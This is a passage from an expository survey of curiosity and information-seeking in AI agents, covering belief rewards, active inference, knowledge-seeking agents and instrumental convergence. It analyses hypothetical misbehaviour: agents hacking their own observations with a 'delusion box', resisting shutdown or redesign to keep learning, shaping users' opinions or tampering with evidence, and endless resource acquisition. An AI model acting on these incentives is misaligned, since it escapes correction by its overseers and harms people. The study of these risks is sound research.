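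Much of the mathematics of POMDPs still applies to belief rewards. Araya-López and colleagues proved that if $\rho$ is convex, the value function is convex too, for any number of steps. Negative entropy is convex but curved, while standard solvers work with flat pieces. The researchers therefore approximated the curve with planes that touch it from below, and proved that the error shrinks as the planes get closer together.

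Many planners combine the two kinds of reward in a weighted sum of task reward and entropy. Calculating the entropy takes a lot of computation when the state varies continuously. Barenboim and Indelman reduced this computation by grouping observations and calculating one entropy for each group. Treating eight observations as one overstates the expected uncertainty by at most 3 bits, and their algorithm splits the groups further until it is guaranteed to choose the same action as the full calculation would.

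The weighted sum still counts uncertainty about the coin as much as uncertainty about anything else. *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2022) describes a planner for robots that handle jointed objects. Its reward includes a measure of task-relevant uncertainty. A perfect measure would assign zero to the coin, but it would also be nearly the same as the value of information, which is hard to compute in the first place.

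### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience developed by Karl Friston and others, makes curiosity part of every decision. It treats perception and action as two ways of reducing a quantity called free energy. An active inference agent does not start with a reward function. Its preferences take the form of a probability distribution $\tilde P(o)$, which gives high probability to the observations it prefers. It chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy:

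$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_o\big[\log \tilde P(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_o\big[D\big(Q(s\,|\,o,a)\,\|\,Q(s\,|\,a)\big)\big]$$

The first expectation measures how well the predicted observations match the agent's preferences. The second is information gain, where $Q(s|a)$ is the predicted belief after action $a$ and $Q(s|o,a)$ is the belief after the agent also sees $o$. Both terms have a minus sign, so an action scores well if it brings preferred observations or informative ones.

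The preferences determine how the agent trades information against preferred outcomes. These formulas use natural logarithms, so the coin provides 0.69 nats of information, which equals 1 bit. The agent will therefore lift the cup even if doing so leads to an outcome that is less probable under $\tilde P$, as long as that outcome is more than half as probable as the one it would otherwise get. Wei shows how to adjust this trade-off. If the preferences come from multiplying a task reward by a number $\lambda$ and converting the result into probabilities, the agent in effect maximises $R + \frac{1}{\lambda} I$, so $1/\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$, and a very large $\lambda$ removes the curiosity.

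*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the benefit with a gambling machine that has three arms. One outer arm increases the player's winnings and the other reduces them, but the player does not know which is which. The middle arm pays nothing but reveals which outer arm wins. A player who has chosen an outer arm can't switch to the other. The paper says the game defeats ordinary Bayesian decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff.

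That holds only for a player who has to fix the whole sequence in advance. A belief-state planner can plan to pull the middle arm and then whichever arm it reveals, which always wins, so it needs no bonus. A simple active inference agent also pulls the middle arm, but only for the information, and it would find an arm that revealed the irrelevant coin just as attractive. The more sophisticated agent that Friston and colleagues propose also works out how it would use what it learns. They still consider it an advantage that expected free energy makes the agent seek information beyond what the task requires.

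Wei's main result explains why the bonus can still help. The original active inference agent plans open-loop, so it ignores the value of information. The information term restores some of that value. Wei bounds the expected reward each planner can lose relative to the ideal planner. If rewards are no larger than 1 and the discount is 0.9, the part of the bound that depends on information gain is proportional to 90 for a plain open-loop planner and to 80 for one that uses expected free energy.

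The improvement is in an upper limit, so it does not prove that the curious agent earns more. Wei's assumptions are also strong. Wei assumes that every observation brings an information gain of at least 2 natural units, or about 2.9 bits, but the tiger problem contains only 1 bit in total. Wei also assumes that preferences are strong enough that the task reward the agent gains from an observation outweighs the further information gain it loses. Wei adopts this second assumption to rule out distraction, so the theorem cannot show that distraction is unlikely.

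The more sophisticated version of the agent plans with future observations in mind, so it doesn't need the bonus to account for the value of information. Adding the bonus counts some of that value twice. Wei concludes that this agent may collect too much information unless $\lambda$ is large enough, and that whether it does depends on the environment.

In one experiment, the extra curiosity did little harm. Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, trained four agents to sort objects by shape. Three used versions of expected free energy, one of them with a reduced weight on reward, and the fourth maximised reward alone. All four collected similar rewards, although the three curious agents explored more. The screen held little besides the objects to be sorted, so the experiment is weaker evidence about agents surrounded by interesting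 things unrelated to their task.

### Being paid to learn and being paid to know

In an ordinary POMDP, the convex value function favours beliefs near certainty. Wei proves that the reward in expected free energy is concave in the belief, which reverses this tendency. The proof starts by writing information gain in another form:

$$I(b,a) = H\big[P(o\,|\,b,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[H[P(o\,|\,s)]\big]$$

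The first term, the entropy of the predicted observation, is concave in the belief. The second term is an average over states, so it is linear in the belief and doesn't affect the concavity.

In the coin example, a look provides 1 bit of information when the agent has no idea which side is up and none when it already knows. An agent rewarded for learning does best when it has something left to learn, and if it runs out, it may be able to create more. If it can toss the coin again by shaking the cup, it can shake, look, collect 1 bit and repeat, and it will continue as long as $\beta$ exceeds the combined penalty for a shake and a look.

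An agent rewarded for certainty looks at the coin once and then leaves it alone, because shaking the cup for a new toss would make the agent uncertain again. Its reward is the negative entropy of its belief after each observation, which Wei shows is convex. Wei suggests that such an agent may be less distracted by information when it also has a task.

The convex reward removes the incentive to create uncertainty, but it does not make the agent ignore the coin. It can even increase the incentive to look at the coin the first time. If the agent is rewarded at every step for what it knows and the coin stays put, a single look keeps producing reward. With a discount of 0.9, that look is worth 10$\beta$ instead of $\beta$.

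An agent that values certainty may also give up useful work to get it. In the machine problem, running a sound machine for an hour earns 10 points but leaves the agent with an average of 0.38 bits of uncertainty about whether the machine has broken. Repairing it loses 2 points and leaves no uncertainty. With one step left, an agent that loses more than about 32 points per bit of uncertainty will repair a machine that it knows is sound.

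### Prediction errors and the noisy television

Learning systems often cannot compute information gain, because they have no explicit probabilities for the possible states of the world. A method that needs less computation trains a network to predict the next observation and gives the agent a bonus reward when the prediction is wrong. If the predictor gives probabilities, the bonus can be the surprise, $-\log_2 P(o)$. Errors are meant to show where the agent still has something to learn.

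Random noise also causes prediction errors. In the standard thought experiment, the agent is in a maze with a television showing static. The agent soon learns to predict the corridors, but it can never predict the static, so it stays in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Rearranging Wei's formula for information gain shows where the extra reward comes from:

$$\underbrace{H\big[P(o\,|\,b,a)\big]}_{\text{expected surprise}} = \underbrace{I(b,a)}_{\text{information gain}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[H[P(o\,|\,s)]\big]}_{\text{noise}}$$

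When the machine in the earlier example has a 0.28 probability of being faulty, the expected surprise from the next item is 0.80 bits. Only 0.19 bits of that is information about the machine. The other 0.61 bits is noise, which would remain even if the agent knew the machine's condition. If the agent watched a television showing only static, all of the surprise would be noise.

Switching from surprise to information gain makes static worthless to the agent only if the designer measures learning about something that stays the same, such as the rules that govern the screen. If the agent's model instead treats the current picture as a hidden state that looking reveals, every new picture brings a real information gain about that state, just as every coin toss does.

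In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) tried a bonus that is largest when a confident prediction fails. They compare it to a scientist setting up an experiment to contradict a strong expectation. If the predictor has confidence $p$, the agent receives $1-p$ when the prediction is right and $p^n$ when it is wrong. This bonus does not fully remove the agent's attraction to noise. For a fair coin toss, $p$ is one half, so the agent still receives at least 0.25 per toss on average, however many tosses it has watched.

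Their experiment tested whether curiosity would draw agents towards each other. Two simulated agents moved around a circle that also held fixed objects and a "shadow" that followed each agent at a set distance. An agent received the same signal whether it crossed the other agent, the other's shadow or its own fixed object, but only a meeting between the two agents produced a signal for both. With only a curiosity bonus, the agents did not prefer each other's company, although earlier researchers had suggested that surprise alone might be enough. The preference did appear when the agents earned rewards for imitating and influencing each other. The setting is tiny, but the result is some evidence against expecting a general drive for information to settle on the subject a designer has in mind. Elon Musk's proposal for a maximally curious AI includes the same expectation.

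### Agents that seek only knowledge

The bonus can also replace the task. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. The agent is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which treats every computable environment as possible and gives simpler ones more weight. Unlike AIXI, the knowledge-seeking agent has no reward to maximise, so it never has to choose between exploring and using what it knows.

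Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out three versions. Each agent gives a probability $w_\nu$ to every possible environment $\nu$, and predicts what it will observe by averaging over them:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)$$

Here $e$ is an observation, and $\nu(e)$ is its probability in environment $\nu$. The versions differ in what they count as success:

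- **Square:** $-\xi(h)$, where $h$ is the whole history of actions and observations. The agent tries to reach a history that it considered improbable.
- **Shannon:** $-\log \xi(h)$, the surprise of the history.
- **KL:** the fall in the entropy of the weights $w_\nu$, which is the information gained about which environment is the real one.

In a world without chance, the Shannon and KL agents have the same goal, because each possible environment predicts exactly one observation and any surprise rules out some of those environments. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both agents eventually behave optimally, by their own standards, in every deterministic computable environment.

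The Shannon and KL agents behave differently when outcomes are random. For example, an agent might have ten pulls to divide between two levers. The first rolls a fair eight-sided die. The second always shows heads or always shows tails, depending on which of two equally likely worlds the agent is in. Pulling the first lever ten times gives the Shannon agent 30 bits of surprise. Using one of those pulls on the second lever would reduce the total to 28, so the Shannon agent never finds out which world it is in. The KL agent pulls the second lever, gains 1 bit of information, and then has nothing more to learn from either lever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point in general terms, that noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from telling environments apart.

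Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, introduced the KL version to deal with chance. They proved that it does not count noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it never takes. They also showed that it avoids actions leading to traps it could not escape. This caution is useful but narrow, because the agent avoids traps only because it would learn less there. It would not count an action as a trap if the action ruined something for somebody else but left the agent free to go on investigating.

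### When curiosity runs out

An agent can learn only so much about something that does not change. Let $H_0$ be its entropy about a fixed hidden quantity at the start, and $H_t$ its entropy after $t$ observations. The expected gain from each observation is the expected fall in entropy, so in the sum over all observations the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[I_t] \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[H_{t-1}-H_t\big] \;=\; H_0-\mathbb{E}[H_T] \;\le\; H_0$$

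The last step holds because entropy is never negative. The limit is 1 bit for the coin, however often the agent looks, and about 226 bits for the order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards.

The same limit applies to the damage that curiosity can do to a task. Let $J$ be the expected task reward of the best plan for the task, and $J_c$ that of the plan the curious agent chooses. Let $I$ and $I_c$ be the total information that the two plans are expected to yield. The curious agent prefers its own plan, so $J_c + \beta I_c \ge J + \beta I$. It follows that

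$$J - J_c \;\le\; \beta\,(I_c - I) \;\le\; \beta H_0$$

With a $\beta$ of 1, an agent that plans perfectly will give up at most 226 points of expected task reward to learn the order of the cards. This limit covers only harms that lower the task reward.

Curiosity about a fixed quantity must also fade. On average, the agent expects a gain of $\epsilon$ bits or more at no more than $H_0/\epsilon$ steps. For the cards and a threshold of a tenth of a bit, that is about 2,260 steps. BayesExp, one of the agents that Aslanides and colleagues describe, uses such a threshold to decide when to stop seeking reward and explore for a while.

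The limit no longer applies if the world keeps changing. If someone shuffles the cards every morning, the agent has another 226 bits to learn every day, and its curiosity never has to end. Weather, markets and people also keep producing new facts, and the agent may be able to produce them itself, as it did by shaking the cup. Whether curiosity runs out therefore depends on what the designer rewards. If $H_0$ is finite, the reward for learning the world's fixed rules will eventually run out, but a reward for learning its present state may continue for as long as the world keeps changing. Even with fixed rules, an agent that considers infinitely many environments possible can start with infinite entropy, and then $H_0$ sets no finite limit on how much it can learn.

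### Why a knowledge-seeker would not fool itself

Agents often find unintended ways to score well. A designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward without hitting anything, and the robot may learn to drive in circles instead. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an extreme version of this problem, in which the agent can control its own senses. It can program a "delusion box", which sits between it and the rest of the world, to replace any incoming observation with another.

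They argue that most agents would use the box. A reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward at every step. They calculate that if the agent could earn an average of 0.5 per step without the box, where the maximum is 1, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent whose goal is defined by observations can use the box to produce those observations. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly can use it to make them predictable, but then it no longer observes the world.

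The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from this. If it programs the box to show heads, it already knows it will see heads, and it remains just as uncertain about the coin under the cup. More generally, altering an observation by a known rule can remove information but never add any, and an agent that looks at a false observation misses the real one. Ring and Orseau conclude that the ideal knowledge-seeker would not consistently use the box, and they suggest that it may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence.

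They argue for this but do not prove it, and whether it holds depends on how the agent represents its goal. Their knowledge-seeker judges possible futures by how many environments each would rule out. Many practical systems instead receive a curiosity bonus, a number that another part of the program calculates. If such an agent learns to maximise that number, it can gain by changing the number directly, as the reward-maximiser can.

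The Square version of the agent is also vulnerable to noise. Ring and Orseau use it in a setting where every environment is deterministic. In a world with real randomness, it could satisfy its goal by pointing its sensors at static, without needing false observations. The KL version avoids this problem because static gives it no information about which environment it is in.

Even a perfect defence against self-deception would protect only the agent's beliefs. Its goal doesn't include the welfare of the people around it, so harming them would count against an experiment only if the harm reduced what the agent could learn later. The agent also has to keep existing to learn. When Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program, they find that the knowledge-seeker becomes more timid and must prevent changes that would stop it from choosing its actions intelligently. A person who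 tried to switch it off or redesign it would be an obstacle to further learning, even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

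## When reducing uncertainty becomes an instrumental drive

The knowledge-seeker protected itself so that it could keep learning, but an agent with a different goal may need to learn in order to achieve that goal. A machine that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases both do better if they know how their tools work and what the people around them are about to do. If nearly every goal gives an agent some reason to find things out, a designer should expect information-seeking even from an agent that gets no curiosity bonus.

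The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave an early general version of this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody counteracts them, including drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and model their own workings. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), which is on Omohundro's website, predicts that such systems will try to get information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

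Most later writers discuss the idea in the form the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some things improve the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These things include many kinds of information. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People have good reasons to file a tax return, for example, but nobody would call that a drive. An instrumental drive for information is likewise just a reason to seek information that many different agents share.

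### The argument in five premises

1. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. It does not know some fact that affects which action is best.
3. It can get evidence about that fact before choosing, and some of the possible evidence would change its choice.
4. The expected improvement is greater than everything the evidence costs the agent.
5. All of this is true for most goals in most situations.

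If the premises hold, most capable agents will devote some resources to reducing their uncertainty. The premises don't determine how much they will devote or what they will do to get the information.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that real agents will come to choose what they expect to serve their goals best. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, and others can exploit it. A system that can rewrite itself therefore has a reason to remove such faults. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes agents that maximise expected utility, but doubts that optimisation must produce them. Buchak's cautious agents are one alternative, and they sometimes refuse free evidence.

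*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection, that accounts of convergence assume a single optimiser with one overriding goal. People pursue conflicting aims in different situations, and language models succeed by adapting to whatever prompt they get. This weakens predictions about long projects, because an assistant whose aims change with every conversation has little reason to build a telescope that it could use only in ten years. But the argument for seeking information holds even for a single decision, since an assistant asked to fix a program does better if it reads the error log first.

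The next two premises are easy to satisfy for at least one fact, but hard to satisfy for any particular fact. Outside toy problems, almost every agent is ignorant of something that matters to it, but also of countless things that don't, such as the coin under the cup.

Bostrom's main qualification to the claim is that more knowledge is not always worth the resources needed to acquire it. Learning takes time, effort and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much knowledge of its own. An agent may also have a strategic reason to stay ignorant, as the owner of the uninspected machine did. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

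### How many goals would want the answer?

Tarsney represents each option by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it leaves open to the agent. If one option's set includes every lottery in another's, the first option is never worse for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever the agent wants.

Free information gives an agent more rules to choose from. In the machine problem, seeing the item adds two rules to "always run" and "always repair": run only after a good item, or run only after a flawed one. Even a saboteur who wants the machine to break gains these two options. Tarsney notes that general results of this kind cover the claim that information is a convergent instrumental goal, and are closely related to Good's theorem.

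The conclusion that information never makes the expected result worse is weak, because it leaves open how often information helps. A toy calculation gives a sense of this. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and the agent must choose between two actions. A goal assigns a random value between 0 and 1 to each of the four combinations of coin side and action. For half of the goals drawn this way, the same action is best whichever way the coin landed, so looking at the coin doesn't help. Averaged over all the goals, looking raises the expected result from 0.617 to 0.667.

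If looking costs $c$, with $c$ no more than 0.5, the share of goals for which it is worthwhile is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-2c)^4$$

With a penalty of 0.05 for looking, looking is still worthwhile for about a third of the goals. With a penalty of 0.1, it is worthwhile for only a fifth. In a reply to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, *The Veto Variable* (2026) concedes a similar point about instrumental convergence in general, which is that an argument does not yield a prediction if it gives the direction of an incentive but not its size.

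Different goals also call for different facts. One agent needs to know about steel prices and another about proteins, so they converge on learning in general but not on any particular subject. The main exceptions are facts that are useful for most goals, such as how the agent's own hardware works or who can switch it off. Omohundro's drive towards self-modelling is a drive to learn facts of this kind.

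### Which facts can matter

A causal influence diagram shows which facts could be worth knowing before anyone has put numbers on them. It has nodes for facts, for the agent's decision and for its utility, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision means that the agent sees that fact before choosing. With one step left, the machine problem has four arrows:

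- the machine's condition → the item
- the machine's condition → earnings
- the item → the decision to run or repair
- the decision → earnings

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact test for whether a fact $X$ can have positive value of information in a problem with one decision. The decision must not affect $X$, since an agent cannot look at a consequence of its choice before choosing. First draw an arrow from $X$ to the decision $D$, if there isn't one already. Then $X$ can be valuable if and only if

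$$X \not\perp U^D \;\big|\; \big(\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}\big)\setminus\{X\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is everything the agent observes, and $U^D$ is the utility that its decision can affect. The condition means that some path still connects $X$ to the utility, given the decision and all the other observations. A fact that the agent sees blocks any path through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that fact. A fact where arrows meet this way blocks the path unless the agent sees that fact or one of its effects.

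The item passes this test because a path leads from it back to the machine's condition and from there to earnings, and the agent doesn't see the condition. The colour of the paint fails because no path leads from it to earnings. If a mechanic has already told the agent the machine's condition, the item fails too, because its only useful path to earnings runs through that condition.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if every path is blocked, no choice of numbers can make the fact valuable, and that if a path is open, some choice of numbers will. An open path therefore does not guarantee that the fact is valuable in a given case. The path from the item, for example, is open even just after a repair, when the item is worthless. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

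In another of their examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In this imaginary population, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and so the grade. Knowing race would not improve the model's predictions while it can see the high school, but it would if the university removed the school from the model's inputs. Taking away one source of information to keep an agent ignorant of something can therefore give the agent a reason to look for another source.

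### Wanting to know and wanting to control

A farmer deciding when to harvest wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow but cannot change the weather. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, the farmer's decision has no instrumental control incentive on the rain. Such an incentive can exist only where a chain of arrows runs from the decision to the fact and on to the utility:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

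Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The system benefits from knowing the user's original opinions, but it can't affect them because they formed before it chose any posts. Its choices can affect the user's later opinions, which in turn affect clicks, so it has an incentive to shape those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the original user. This removes the incentive to change the user's opinions but leaves a reason to learn the user's tastes. Designers can therefore sometimes remove an agent's incentive to control something while leaving it a reason to learn about it.

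The two incentives can also be linked. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes an incentive to intervene "for better information" and uses a step count as its example. The agent gains nothing by fixing the count at a particular number, but it can benefit from controlling how the count responds to other facts.

The same is true of the item in the machine problem. Forcing every item to be flawed would make the item useless as a clue. But if the agent could make an item flawed exactly when the machine is faulty, the clue's value would rise from 0.48 to 2.24. An agent that only wants to know something may therefore have a good reason to interfere with the source of its evidence.

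### How stakes and cost set the amount of checking

In the tiger problem, the agent should stop listening at a lead of three when each report costs 1. Near certainty, extending the lead by one takes about 1.43 more listens and divides the chance of opening the wrong door by about 5.7. If $L$ is the difference in reward between the two doors and $c$ is the cost of a listen, the agent should keep extending a lead of $k$ roughly as long as

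$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^{k} < 0.58\,\frac{L}{c}$$

The best lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the stakes to the penalty for listening. The table shows the effect of lowering that penalty while the tiger stays equally dangerous.

| Cost of one listen | Best lead | Average number of listens | Average total cost | Chance of meeting the tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1 in 183 |
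| 0.1 | 4 | 5.7 | 0.57 | 1 in 1,032 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 8.6 | 0.086 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 0.001 | 7 | 10.0 | 0.010 | 1 in 188,000 |
| 0.000001 | 11 | 15.7 | 0.000016 | 1 in 193 million |

Cutting the penalty for listening by a factor of a thousand raises the best lead only from 3 to 7. The agent listens a little more than twice as often, and its total penalty for listening is far smaller. So an agent that values information in the ordinary way can do only a modest amount of checking, even when the stakes are high and the penalty for sensing is small.

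This slow growth depends on each new report being independent of the others and just as reliable. Some kinds of evidence improve much more slowly. Suppose the cost of the agent's remaining errors is $a/h$, where $h$ is the amount of hardware it uses for checking, and each unit of hardware costs $c$. Total cost is lowest when $h = \sqrt{a/c}$, so a thousandfold fall in the price of hardware multiplies the amount used by about 32. An agent could run few checks and still use a lot of equipment on them.

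### The agent that keeps counting its paperclips

Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then repeat the tests to be more certain. Each further test is much less useful than the last, but Bostrom argues that the agent will keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives a version with ten paperclips as an example of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure at humanity's expense.

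In the terms of the tiger problem, Bostrom has set the cost of listening to zero, so no lead is high enough.

Checking has no downside because the agent has no other use for its resources, but even a small downside is enough to end it. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake in the paperclips, and each test divides that chance by ten. Each test also requires expanding the testing equipment, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the paperclips destroyed, perhaps because it provokes somebody. The agent should run seven tests and stop. If the risk is one in a trillion, it should run ten. It doesn't need a second goal to make it stop, because losing the paperclips would defeat the only goal it has.

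Bostrom's agent also does not discount the future, but discounting alone wouldn't stop it from testing. If a test requires no sacrifice, even a heavily discounted benefit is a reason to run it. Bostrom makes a related point about an agent colonising space, for which discounting shrinks future losses as well as future gains. Discounting matters more when the agent must give something up now for a result much later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a benefit a century away counts for about 1/38,000 of its undiscounted value.

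A deadline is more effective. If the goal is to have 32 paperclips at midnight, tests after midnight have no value because they can't lead to a correction. The agent might still take extreme measures before midnight.

Finally, an agent will keep checking forever only if it always has doubts that further tests could reduce. It can always suspect that its memory or senses are faulty, and *Superintelligence* raises the possibility that it merely hallucinated the paperclips. But an agent that hallucinated the paperclips might hallucinate the tests too, and it has no reason to run tests that couldn't reduce its doubt.

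Bostrom's conclusion follows from his conditions, and he states the most important one openly. An agent with a modest goal won't necessarily cover the planet in testing equipment, because most actions have drawbacks. But the agent weighs only drawbacks for its own goal. If its expansion harms people who can't threaten the paperclips, that harm gives it no reason to stop. Bostrom's strongest claims about unlimited resource acquisition therefore concern a superintelligence without serious rivals, which could ignore most resistance.

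### Keeping options open until the objective is known

An agent may also be uncertain about what it is supposed to achieve. If it expects to find out later, it has a reason to avoid doing anything now that would leave it unable to act on the answer.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) introduced a measure of how well placed an agent is to pursue a range of goals. For a state $s$, a discount $\gamma$ and a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions $R$, with $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1,

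$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from $s$ if its reward function were $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

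For example, a robot in a hallway between two rooms can stay there or enter either room, but the doors lock behind it. If the reward for each of the three states is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a locked room has a POWER of 0.5, because the robot must accept whatever reward is there. The hallway has a POWER of 0.75, because the robot can choose the highest of the three rewards, which is 0.75 on average.

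High POWER doesn't mean the robot will stay in the hallway. If it knows its reward function, it should go straight to the best state, which is one of the locked rooms two times out of three. It has a reason to keep both rooms available only while it doesn't know which is better.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study this situation as an assistance game in which the human reveals the true reward function at some time $t$. Until then the agent has no way of learning more about it. They prove that the expected value of a plan, expressed per step, is

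$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)\big]$$

where $\bar R$ is the average of the reward functions the agent considers possible. The first part is what the agent expects to earn while it is still guessing. The second is how well it can do from wherever it is when the answer arrives.

Suppose the robot's owner wants it in one of the two rooms. It earns 1 per step in that room and 0 elsewhere. The robot assigns probability 0.7 to the left room being the one the owner wants. Its POWER is 0.7 in the left room, 0.3 in the right room and 1 in the hallway, from which it can go wherever the owner says. With a discount of 0.9, entering the left room at once is worth 0.63. If the robot will learn which room the owner wants at step 3, waiting is worth $0.9^4$, or 0.656, so it should wait. If it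 won't learn this until step 4, waiting is worth only 0.590, so it should enter the left room at once.

The owner might instead have a fixed probability $p$ of answering at each step. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent can then solve an ordinary MDP, with discount $(1-p)\gamma$ and reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big]$$

This reward is $9p$ in the hallway and $0.7 + 6.3p$ in the left room, so the robot should wait if $p$ is above about 26%. If the answer is unlikely ever to come, the agent does best by following its average guess.

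The example also shows how options and information depend on each other. In the hallway, the owner's answer raises the robot's future reward from 0.7 to 1 per step. In a locked room, the answer is worth nothing because the robot cannot act on it. Turner and colleagues compare their agent to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders before the first customer arrives. The restaurant stays able to use the customer's answer, even though it isn't trying to discover what the customer wants.

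They also warn that maximising POWER around people may be bad. POWER measures what the agent can do, and an agent that maximises it may come to prevent people from correcting the agent. A robot that took a building's only master key would gain POWER while everybody else lost access. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proposes a method that penalises an agent for increasing or decreasing its ability to do other tasks.

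### Objections to convergence

Critics of instrumental convergence mostly dispute the claim that AI systems will seek power, but several of their points also apply to information. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that something is useful for many goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

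The same distinctions separate reading an error log from breaking into a rival's computer. The five premises support the claim that agents will often seek information. Predicting that they will spy or steal to get it requires a further premise, that the agent's goal gives little or no weight to the harm this causes.

Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which that weight is missing. A superintelligent system that has to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person several tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this for the same goal, and it refused on the grounds that the aim was to save lives. He argues that language models understand such instructions far better than the systems in older thought experiments, which received a crude objective in code.

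Turner replies in his dissertation that an AI may know what people wanted and still not do it. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood the experiment's downsides, but weak evidence about whether a more capable agent would act on the same understanding halfway through a difficult project.

Thorstad also criticises the mathematics behind power-seeking. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* shows that agents with more options have more POWER under most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Thorstad imagines replacing the state in which an agent is switched off with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, most reward functions, in this sense of "most", favour entering it.

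In the hallway example, if the left door led to ten connected closets instead of one room, the POWER behind it would rise from 0.5 to about 0.91. But if the closets differ only in the numbers on their doors, a sensible robot should have no more reason to prefer that door than before. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem can say either that agents really would prefer Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless, or that agents would see that its states are all alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

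He adds that an agent acts on its own values, so what it would do under shuffled values may be irrelevant. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad makes a similar point about designers, who do not choose reward functions at random. Thorstad also cites Gallow's finding that, if one assumes little about the designers, only a few tendencies converge: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance.

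These criticisms weaken the basic case for information less than the case for power. Good's theorem compares the same agent with and without free evidence, so it doesn't depend on counting possible goals. The coin calculation is more vulnerable because its result, that looking helps with half of all goals, depends on drawing goals at random. That fraction could be far off for the goals that training produces.

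Tarsney identifies another limit, which is that no measure of power useful across all goals can rank every pair of options, because some options are better for one goal and worse for another. The same is true of information, since nobody can tell whether an agent would prefer a map of the ocean floor or a list of its overseers' passwords without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney expects convergence to predict behaviour better when an agent has a real chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal. The comparable case for information is an agent that could learn nearly everything while giving up almost nothing.

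## Exploration that cannot be undone, and cautious alternatives

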